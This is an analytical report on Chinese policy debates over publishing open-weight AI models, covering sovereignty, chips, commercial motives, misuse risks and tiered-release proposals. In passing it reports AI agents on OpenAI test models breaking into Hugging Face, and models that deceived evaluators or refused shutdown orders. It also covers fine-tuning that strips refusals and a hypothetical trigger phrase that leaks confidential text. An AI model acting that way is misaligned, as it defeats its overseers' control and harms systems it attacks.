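ModelScope's survey was larger than the 2025 one, with just over 10,000 usable responses, but its questions were worded more in favour of openness. To measure trust, Dai and colleagues asked what the core value of deep open source was. Every option except an open-ended "other" was a benefit, so the 53.9% who chose trust-building had not weighed it against any risk. The survey also asked what respondents' own applications were mainly for, and 6.9% chose safety governance. This suggests that few members work mainly on safety, though a community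 could still find faults together, since people also find them while doing other work.

Dai and colleagues also report that 96% of a self-selected group of developers were ready to publish what they had built from community resources. Of the whole group, 45.5% were very willing, 35.5% would share if it did not touch their trade secrets or competitive advantage, and 14.9% wanted something in return, such as computing subsidies, certificates or publicity. So about half would share only on terms that protected or rewarded them, which looks more like Nash reasoning than Kantian.

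### The intelligence divide

The other April report, from Zhejiang University's centre for international communication and the Wuzhen Digital Civilization Institute, begins with inequality between countries. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究* ("The evolving global intelligence divide and paths to inclusion"), distinguish the new divide from older gaps in internet access and digital skills. A country can now have good connections and skilled users and still depend on foreign computing power, models, data and rules.

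Fang and colleagues trace the divide to an "impossible triangle" of technology, capital and politics. On technology, they cite estimates that the computing to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million, and they put Africa's share of the world's data centres at about 1%. On capital, they note that private AI investment in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, twelve times the Chinese figure. On politics, they blame export controls on advanced chips. The name is a little misleading, because economists usually use it for three goals of which only two can be met at once, while Fang and colleagues describe barriers that reinforce one another. They also argue that the public interest loses out to private and national interests.

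They think DeepSeek's combination of openness, efficiency and low cost can break the triangle. They want models, data and basic computing power to become "intelligent public goods" (智能公共物品) that countries could obtain, inspect and adapt. Companies, they say, could still profit from innovation. A developing country that now calls foreign APIs would gain its own ability to adapt models locally, without waiting for an American company to decide to do the work.

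The access argument is most persuasive when it concerns who decides what a model is for. Open weights spare a country the cost of training a model, but they do not relieve its shortage of data centres or lift the controls on chips. Fang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that the real bottleneck for most developing countries is often the organisation needed to turn a model into a service. They ask for shared computing centres, training and local data as well as models. They also want minimum safety and ethical standards, so that open-source technology does not spread without regulation.

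Diplomats have presented the argument with fewer qualifications. In July 2026, the Chinese government hosted a panel at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva, with officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives among the speakers. According to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026), Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the audience that open source was "good for all countries and all groups and all people". The remark includes no limits, but it is compatible with the warning about weapons he gave in Shanghai a year earlier if he meant that openness is good on the whole and needs limits. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026), an opinion article published in the state press later that month, is just as categorical. It describes closed and open-weight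 models as opposing paradigms and accuses closed developers of keeping the gains from AI within a handful of companies.

### Possession of the weights as sovereignty

Chinese legal scholars also favour open weights because whoever hosts a model can turn it off. Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law and his co-author Xu Lei develop this point in *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, a June 2026 journal article. They treat "security sovereignty defence" as one of China's strategic reasons for publishing weights.

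Cheung and Wang (2026) explain the reasoning in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. A ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system, and may lose the service whenever the owner chooses. If it switches to a Chinese closed model, the data stays in the country and the authorities can supervise the provider, but the provider can still stop the service. The ministry avoids that risk only if it has the weights on its own machines. Cheung and Wang add that having the weights also allows government, financial and military users to run a model entirely offline and fine-tune it on classified data.

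Gu Lingyun of Peking University reached a similar view at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened in May 2026. Gu called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", but also worried that neither developer nor regulator can trace them after release. Both remarks follow from the fact that neither a foreign supplier nor the Chinese authorities can undo a release.

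The fear of being cut off has a basis in recent events. Park (2026) reports in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, an article on a technology news site, that the US Department of Commerce restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models in June 2026. Four days later, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Park thinks the timing was deliberate. Whatever Zhipu intended, a foreign company that had built its products on Fable 5 would have had good reason to want a model that no government could withdraw.

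Chinese state media have added that open models are a useful fallback even for Americans. *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026), published in China Daily, reports that GLM-5.2 helped to analyse and contain the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. In this case an American company benefited from having an open model available, but one incident cannot show how often defenders will need one.

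The sovereignty argument is a weaker case for open release than its supporters sometimes suggest. It gives Chinese state users a reason to demand a model's weights but only a weak reason to want them published, because a government can hold weights that aren't public. China's ministries could require a domestic company to install a private copy, and the army would presumably prefer one that its opponents don't have.

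The case for open models is much stronger for countries other than China. A government in Southeast Asia might buy a private copy of a model from Alibaba, but it would need Alibaba's agreement and perhaps Beijing's permission. If the weights are public, it needs neither. Public weights don't guarantee that it can run the model well or keep it up to date.

Sovereignty can also justify withholding technology from other countries. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* ("Technological autonomy in AI governance"), Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University, extends the idea of national sovereignty over cyberspace to AI. He argues that each state has the right to manage its own technological development, choose its partners and retaliate in kind against restrictions. On this account, a state could withhold technology in retaliation and still be acting within its sovereignty, though this would harm the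 countries that relied on that technology.

The draft export controls of October 2026 show both the strength and the limit of the argument for possessing open weights. A commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, said that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release. Existing copies are therefore safe, as the argument predicts. But large models that officials judge to be world-leading could face restrictions, so having current weights does not guarantee access to future ones. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as Beijing signalling that it can shut off the supply, even if it has no plan to do so now.

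### Scarce computing power

The argument from innovation begins with a shortage of advanced chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the equipment for making advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two events as a double shock that left Chinese commentators asking how their developers could compete.

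The shortage has persisted. Cheung and Wang cite a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The transcript circulated on GitHub, a site where anyone can post files, so the figure warrants some caution. In 2025, the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed at all.

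Zhang and Xu argue that publishing models offsets this disadvantage through what they call "intellectual spillover" (智力溢出). When a company with few chips publishes its model, developers elsewhere study, test and improve it on their own machines, and the company can then use what they learn. Zheng Xiaolong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has also written that an open-source community lets China draw on a global network of innovators while keeping its technology independent. But in an earlier article, *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, Zheng and Li Jiatong (2025) found strengths and weaknesses in both approaches.

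Publishing a model's weights can also help a company reach more users than its own computing power allows. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Once it published the weights, other companies could offer the model from their own data centres. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as turning other firms' computing power into a competitive advantage. Moonshot gains users and influence, although much of the revenue may go to the companies that run the servers.

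Neither mechanism provides the chips for the next full training run. Outsiders may discover a better method or produce a useful fine-tuned version, but for the most ambitious models, getting enough chips is the larger problem. American laboratories can also read the technical reports and examine the weights, and they have far more computing power to apply what they learn. The argument works best for a follower that gains more from outside help than its rivals gain from its secrets, and it weakens as the follower catches up.

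Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the chip shortage probably pushed Chinese developers to find many of the efficient methods that they then published. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the companies gave the methods away. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in a steady supply of open models.

American law has so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang report that Zhang and Xu saw an opportunity here, since weights that a Chinese company uploads to Hugging Face count as published under American law. The American government can keep chips out of China,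 but it had no comparable way to keep Chinese models out of the rest of the world. That may change, as American politicians were discussing bans based on country of origin by July 2026. Zhang and Xu also expect countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese standards with them, which they call "using technology to carry rules".

### Open models and Chinese chips

Publishing models openly may help Chinese chipmakers more than it helps Chinese model developers. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from its hardware and partly from CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use its chips. A company that buys a rival chip must rewrite or adapt its programs, which may then run slowly or fail. Few customers will take that trouble for an unproven chip, and without customers the chipmaker gets little practice fixing these problems.

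An open-weight model helps break this circle. Engineers at Huawei or Cambricon, two Chinese chipmakers, can download a popular model without a contract with its developer, see exactly which calculations it performs, and tune their software until it runs fast. Every customer who wants that model then has a working alternative to Nvidia, and the engineers can apply what they learned to other models with a similar design. Hugging Face reported that by October 2025, companies in China were running strong open-weight models on Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's chips, and had begun to train some models on domestic chips too. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, told a Beijing forum in March 2026 that hardware makers often need open models to show that their performance has improved, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), a brief news item.

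Liang claimed in the same transcript that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia. He also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity remains limited. Open weights can ease the software problem, but they can't increase chip production or make each chip faster.

As with sovereignty, private arrangements could achieve part of this. DeepSeek could share its weights only with Huawei, under a confidentiality agreement. Publication, however, reaches every chipmaker at once, including small ones that no leading developer would bother to negotiate with, and creates customers who all want to run the same model. It also helps foreign competitors such as AMD and Nvidia, which can tune their own chips for the same models just as freely. The net benefit to China depends on Chinese chipmakers being further behind, which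 they clearly are at present.

*From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* supports both the spillover and domestic-chip arguments, but Zhang and Xu object to calling open-weight models open source. They believe that the licences and the legal nature of weights depart from the open-source tradition. This matters for innovation because outsiders cannot repeat the developer's work with weights alone. Zhang and Xu want better law, infrastructure and community governance to turn open weights into something closer to public infrastructure.

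### Commercial motives and the companies that hold back

Most of these arguments describe benefits to countries or to the public, but companies decide whether to publish their models. Cheung and Wang quote an unusually direct explanation from Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu. He said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's R1 changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders. They saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from its API and from partnerships. In his words, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." He also said that American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market.

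Li's account changes the payoffs in the earlier example. Suppose publishing brings a company fame, trust and outside improvements worth two extra points. If Company B publishes, Company A now gets 5 points from publishing and 4 from staying closed. If B stays closed, A gets 3 from publishing and 2 from staying closed. A does better by publishing in both cases, even if it has no concern for the common good. This seems to explain the wave of Chinese releases after January 2025 better than the spread of Kantian reasoning does, because the companies that published were mostly newcomers or followers with a reputation to build.

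Outside observers mention less friendly motives. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, gives five explanations, including national prestige and a wish to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. A free model of similar quality makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, where customers came to depend on one supplier. In her view, Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the cloud services and other products around them. These motives don't make the models less useful to the people who download them, but they do suggest that the suppliers will keep releasing models only as long as it serves their interests.

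Chinese supporters of openness generally accept the profit motive. *Some thoughts on artificial intelligence models and open source*, an article in a Chinese computing journal, calls for large language models to become shared infrastructure that the whole world maintains. It also says that combining free innovation with business models is the key to a healthy open-source ecosystem. Finding a business model that pays for training is difficult. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the developers' commercial strategies are viable in the long term, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that openness won Chinese companies global adoption and trust at the cost of revenue.

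Some of the largest companies have drawn the opposite conclusion from Zhipu's. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family, but it kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access through an API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside the company, in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and managers prioritized API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's institute had helped write the case for cooperation six months before.

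Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba again released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights in November 2026. This time Alibaba may have had reasons besides money. The commerce ministry had proposed its export controls the month before, and Tencent and Moonshot AI were weakening their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before release.

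## Misuse and loss of control in Chinese risk reports

In late 2026, Moonshot AI and Tencent weakened their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, responding to a danger that Chinese scholars and standards experts had already described. These writers object to particular consequences of publishing models, above all that a developer can no longer enforce its safeguards or take a model back, but they seldom ask developers to stop publishing altogether. Many also warn of loss of control, though few explain why open weights would make it worse.

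### Four consequences of publication

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, a method Concordia AI and Z.AI describe in their open-weight framework. Moonshot has tried to limit the damage in advance. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding skills. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model was only trained to withhold. Removing the data leaves less to bring out, though a skilled attacker could still teach the model the missing techniques.

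Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard depends on what other models can already do, so it seems to allow an open model that is as good at hacking as the best existing one. By Moonshot's unverified figures, the filtered version was worse at attacks than an unfiltered one but better than the company's previous model.

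Open models can cause unintended harm because a flaw in a base model can pass to every model built from it. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that defects in open-source base models can spread and grow as users fine-tune and deploy them. For example, a certain phrase might make a base model reveal confidential text. A company that fine-tunes the model for hospitals may never discover the phrase, and its product will probably have the same weakness. Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. If a Qwen base model had such a flaw, the maintainer of each affected derivative would have to learn of it and repair it separately.

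According to Cheung and Wang, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026 that neither the developer nor the regulator can trace a model's files once people have modified them and passed them on. This is a particular problem for Chinese regulators because their rules have mostly covered public online services inside China. They can order a provider to suspend such a service, but they have no list of the people running a downloaded model.

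Even the origin of a well-known model can be unclear. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which was launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. A customer who didn't know this would have had no reason to apply a warning about DeepSeek V3 to Rakuten's model. Rakuten's files were available to inspect, which is less likely for a modified copy on a private server.

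Gu also worried that nobody can recall published weights. Huang Li draws the firmest conclusion from this danger in 开源大模型的不确定风险治理 ("Uncertainty risk governance of open-source large models"), a 2026 journal article supported by a major project of the National Social Science Fund. As Cheung and Wang summarise the article, Huang is concerned about models whose published weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find system vulnerabilities. Huang would put such models on a list of models that developers may not publish.

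The "uncertainty" in Huang's title is a particular problem for open weights. A company can withdraw most products if they turn out to be harmful, but a developer of open weights has to judge the danger before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model. This favours caution when the possible harm is very large. The argument is weaker for ordinary models, where the worst outcome is limited and delay also has drawbacks.

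Huang's second example is more ambiguous than the first. "System vulnerabilities" could mean flaws in other people's software that the model helps an attacker find, or weaknesses in the AI system itself that its weights reveal. If it means flaws in other software, the danger comes from the model's hacking skill, so removing hacking data from its training would help. If it means weaknesses in the AI system, the danger comes from letting outsiders examine the weights, and even a model that can't hack could still be exposed.

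A senior machine-learning engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the most advanced weights changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run these models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for Huang's biological example, because someone seeking help with a pathogen might need only one copy of the model, running for a few days on rented servers. The engineer was also talking about threats to China, while most of the people a published model could harm live elsewhere.

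### Open models in the official frameworks

Technical Committee 260 and the national computer emergency response centre released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights, from a government that had generally supported open models. Open models are a small part of the document, which covers nearly thirty risks.

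The drafters link open models to both misuse and inherited flaws. They write that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Their countermeasure is to strengthen the "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it addresses only half of the problem. A careful company can use such an assessment to check whether its product has inherited a defect, but the assessment would not stop a criminal, who has no reason to run one, from fine-tuning a model to write ransomware.

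Framework 2.0 covers weapons separately, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This is a warning about misuse, in which people lose control of dangerous knowledge, though the English is easy to misread as describing an AI system that escapes its operators. The fear is that extremists and terrorists will obtain the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model.

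One proposed countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This is useful for open weights because every copy of the model lacks the excluded knowledge, whereas a hosted service's filter doesn't carry over to downloaded copies. Moonshot later took the same approach with data on hacking. But exclusion does not address the stated danger very well, because a model that learned nothing about nerve agents in training can still explain a paper on them that a search program retrieves.

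The drafters also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the level depends on where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is. These factors do not include whether the weights are public. Wide use raises the risk, but nobody can measure how widely people use a downloaded model.

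Non-binding frameworks still matter in China because standards can follow quickly. Four months after releasing the first framework in 2024, the committee published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire reported that China's standards body had begun drafting rules on releasing and reusing open models. Such rules could supply the measures against misuse missing from the 2025 text.

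The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, gives the framework's guiding principle as strengthening awareness of risk and ensuring security and controllability, which is almost the wording of the second view in Xi's July speech. Version 3.0 keeps the earlier sequence of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively, but updates the list of risks and adjusts the measures. The notice mentions no risk or countermeasure specific to open models, so it doesn't show whether the committee kept, strengthened or dropped the 2025 passage.

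A detailed account by the South Korean news site OhmyNews focuses on AI agents and robots, which version 3.0 treats as separate sources of risk. The drafters discuss real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused orders to shut down. They recommend that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human approve high-risk actions. They also recommend that organisations revoke a retired agent's credentials and stop any processes it has left running. OhmyNews lists the five risk levels as new, but they were already in version 2.0.

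Version 3.0 of the framework classes supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. Its appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, can cover being cut off from a technology as well as being harmed by it. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework's idea of safety to support both publishing weights, which protects users from a cut-off, and withholding a model that criminals could use.

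The government's actions in the summer of 2026 suggest that it did not yet think the dangers were reason enough to stop companies from publishing open models. Webster concludes that officials were willing to accept the risks of publishing Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. That seems right for those models, since nobody stopped the companies from publishing them, but it is weak evidence of how officials would treat stronger ones.

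### Two safety institutes on the same question

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) led a more international report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, which the World Internet Conference published in December 2025. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge headed the work. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the model developer MiniMax and universities in several countries.

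Zeng and his colleagues start from the fact that models move beyond the reach of any one authority, which also troubled Gu. They include the "application and proliferation of foundational models" among the ways in which AI risks cross borders, and say that national or regional rules "struggle to impose effective constraints". Gu was worried about what a Chinese regulator can see, while Zeng and his colleagues conclude that countries need a shared system of governance centred on the United Nations. Their opening survey of pressing risks covers weaknesses in the technology, such as models whose reasoning nobody can interpret, and failures that could spread between power, transport and financial systems, but it does not single out published weights.

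Zeng and his colleagues also argue that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may hurt the countries that impose them. Open weights are an obvious reason the controls have not worked, since a model that anyone can download needs no export licence. The ease of downloading these models would also make it hard for a UN body to enforce a safety rule on them. Zeng and his colleagues present the spread of AI despite American controls as a failure of blockades, and the difficulty of enforcing safety rules as a reason for cooperation.

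Using data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, they report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures don't show that openness is to blame, because they don't distinguish open models from closed ones. Some of the rise probably reflects wider use of AI and more attention to it. They also cite China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and on safety assessments as the country's response, but these rules apply mainly to services, not to people who run a model privately.

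Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI discussed how China weighs the risks of open-weight models against their benefits in an essay of 30 September 2026, "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Concordia AI's other writing that autumn was similarly balanced. On 10 September it reported in its newsletter that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology. In late October, after the commerce ministry proposed export controls, Concordia AI wrote in the newsletter that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

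Concordia AI explained its caution most fully in the framework it wrote with Z.AI. The framework lists misuse, but not loss of control, among the dangers that openness makes worse.

### Is loss of control a danger of openness?

If a hosted model starts acting against its provider's wishes, the provider can shut it down for everyone. Once a model's weights are published, separate organisations run their own copies and no operator can stop them all, so loss of control is harder to contain. Publishing the weights does not change them, so it does not make the model more likely to act against its operators. Fine-tuning might, if a user trained away the model's tendency to accept human correction, either deliberately or while trying to make it more persistent.

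Sheehan and Singer's account of Framework 2.0 contains no such link. The framework puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and says that people should keep "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning switches that cut off a system at once. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the discussion of extreme risks was one of the framework's most important updates. He mentioned AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

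A one-click switch works only if someone is in a position to press it. A bank that runs a downloaded model can install a switch on its own servers, and it will work as well as one on a hosted model. But it will not affect copies at other companies, and a user who does not want a switch can leave it out. The controls on agents in version 3.0 have the same limit. They can protect a responsible organisation whether its model is open or closed, but they work only if whoever runs the agent wants to control it.

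In public, officials and scientists also tend to treat loss of control as a danger of advanced AI in general. The day after the committee released version 3.0, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was answering a question about warnings from American researchers and did not mention open models. At a workshop in Shanghai that July, Andrew Yao named misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion as the main risks of frontier AI. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), a summary of the event by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, does not record him connecting any of these risks with published weights.

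Misuse and loss of control should be considered separately because progress on one need not bring progress on the other. Concordia AI's monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's closed models, which shows that a model does not have to be open to cause this kind of trouble.

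DeepSeek comes closest to tying loss of control to openness. In a safety report described by the Bulgarian news site Actualno in late 2026, the company lists four systemic risks: cybercrime, chemical or biological danger, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model reaches or passes the frontier of capability in one of these areas, DeepSeek may stop releasing it with open weights unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. Loss of control can thus count against publication even without evidence that the model would help a criminal. DeepSeek says it based its limits mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. Actualno says the policy resulted directly from a sharp change in Chinese attitudes over the past year, which it attributes to more autonomous models and the publication of Framework 3.0. That account is plausible but goes further than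 DeepSeek's own explanation.

Some Chinese texts do not distinguish misuse from loss of control. The English text of the July 2025 Shanghai Jiao Tong report mentions safety risks but names neither. Jia and colleagues say that releasing frontier models is a challenge for safety governance, but they do not make clear whether they mean a terrorist using a model, an agent that ignores its operators or an ordinary data leak. The omission matters because their remedy is more cooperation among developers. Cooperation might well help with shared tests for deceptive models, but it would do much less to stop a user who has already downloaded the weights and wants to do harm.

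### The reply that outsiders can inspect open models

Supporters of openness answer that closed models are harder to check. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, made this argument in July 2026. It was responding to Western critics who, it said, equate open source with uncontrolled spread and closed source with responsible order. It argued that open models can heal themselves, because researchers, companies and independent developers can examine how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and build protections without waiting for one provider to issue an update. It added that wider use gives people more chances to find and correct a model's faults.

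The reply is strong for flaws inherited from a base model. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes the base model reveal confidential text, she can publish a test for it, and companies that built on the model have good reason to run the test and fix their copies. Moonshot also says open-weight models help defence by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention.

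The same process works badly when the problem is a capability that some users want. If researchers discover that a model helps with hacking, they can publish a version that does not, but a criminal will keep using the original. Inspection still helps the next developer decide what to leave out of training or whether to publish.

Access to a model's weights can help outside researchers study loss of control, because they can look inside the model for signs that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Through an API, they see only its answers. Looking inside could reveal a dangerous tendency before developers give similar models more authority. Yao told the Shanghai workshop that AI safety cannot come from isolation and needs open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. His remark does not amount to a case for open weights, because a laboratory can publish its tests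 while keeping a model closed, or give selected researchers access to the weights under contract.

Outside study also matters because companies have published so little safety testing of their own. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety-test results for only 3.6%, or about 31. Open weights allow others to run the missing tests, but only after the model is available to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

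Besides relying on inspection, Yuyuan Tantian asks in the same commentary who should disclose vulnerabilities, report serious incidents and govern derived versions after release. It also calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before a developer releases a model, when the results can still affect the decision to publish.

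## Proposals to grade models and withhold the most dangerous weights

Under graded release (分级管理), developers would publish ordinary models freely, submit stronger ones for review, and keep the weights of the most dangerous ones private. Small companies, disabled developers and chip engineers can get much of what they want from models that pose little danger. The worst cases that critics of open release raise, such as help with a biological weapon, involve only a few models, so withholding those few might take little away from these users.

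The compromise is harder to maintain for the most capable models. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers would want access to the strongest model, which is also the one a reviewer is most likely to withhold. Much therefore depends on what puts a model in a higher tier, who decides, what the developer must then do, and whether complying gives the developer any protection from lawsuits.

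### The scholars' schemes

Chinese legal scholars were writing about tiers before DeepSeek released R1. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an article on the legal governance of open-source models in 2024, and he led the group that drafted the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. The Model Law has no official standing and does not bind companies, though legislators can borrow from it. Its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Cheung and Wang explain that it grew out of the academy's own research on AI ethics review and regulation, and that neither the State Council nor the national legislature's standing committee asked for it.

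Zhang Linghan, who directs the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote with He Jiaxin in 2025 about legal safeguards for responsible innovation in open-source AI. A June 2026 article by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argues for publishing weights but also supports tiers, with stricter rules for some models than others. Cheung and Wang count all of these scholars as supporters of tiered regulation, but they do not attribute a specific threshold, deciding authority or liability exemption to any of them.

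Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a more definite scheme at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. He divided open-source technology into three tiers:

- For basic and general-purpose technology, developers would file a notice with the regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only in a limited way under strict control.

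Chen would apply controls based on how much a technology matters to the state. No test score defines words such as "strategic" and "core", so someone has to judge which technologies they cover. Filing, security assessment and export control are all government procedures, which suggests that officials would decide, but Cheung and Wang name no ministry in their summary and mention no relief from liability for developers.

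That omission could lead a cautious company to publish nothing, even if its model was safe enough to pass the security assessment. Suppose a company passes and publishes its model, and a criminal then fine-tunes it to write ransomware. If the law protected developers who had passed, the company could point to its assessment when a victim sued. Without that protection, it would have paid for the assessment and would still face the lawsuit.

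Huang Li proposes that the government keep a negative list of models that can help someone do things such as make a chemical or biological weapon or find system vulnerabilities. The weights of listed models would stay private. Deciding which models to list would be harder, because many coding models can find some vulnerability in some system. The list would need a minimum level of ability, or it would cover far more models than intended. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the proposal also includes no exemption from liability for unlisted models.

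Chen's and Huang's triggers can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. A model unusually good at designing computer chips could count as core technology under Chen's scheme without helping anyone build a weapon, while a modest biology model with no strategic value could belong on Huang's list. A regulator that wants to protect both China's technical lead and public safety would need both tests, and should say which one it is applying when it stops a release. In Europe, *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers, but bases them on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

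### The talks of summer 2026

The government was considering its own restrictions while scholars debated. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three anonymous sources who described meetings in June and early July 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The commerce ministry led the meetings with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and officials from the state planning agency also attended. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

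The rest of the agenda suggests that the officials were worried mostly about foreign governments and competitors. They discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who can fund domestic AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the authorities were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. These fears give officials a reason to keep Chinese technology at home, which is a different aim from keeping dangerous weights away from criminals everywhere.

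Reuters could not establish how any restrictions would work, but pointed to the May roundtable for hints. It described a top tier of the "most sensitive frontier models", which developers could not publish or could release only within China. In Cheung and Wang's account of Chen's scheme, frontier technology belongs in the middle tier, so a company with a very strong model would face an assessment rather than a ban.

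### The export draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted (allowed only with a licence). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one"), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six of the AI entries as banned and seventeen as restricted.

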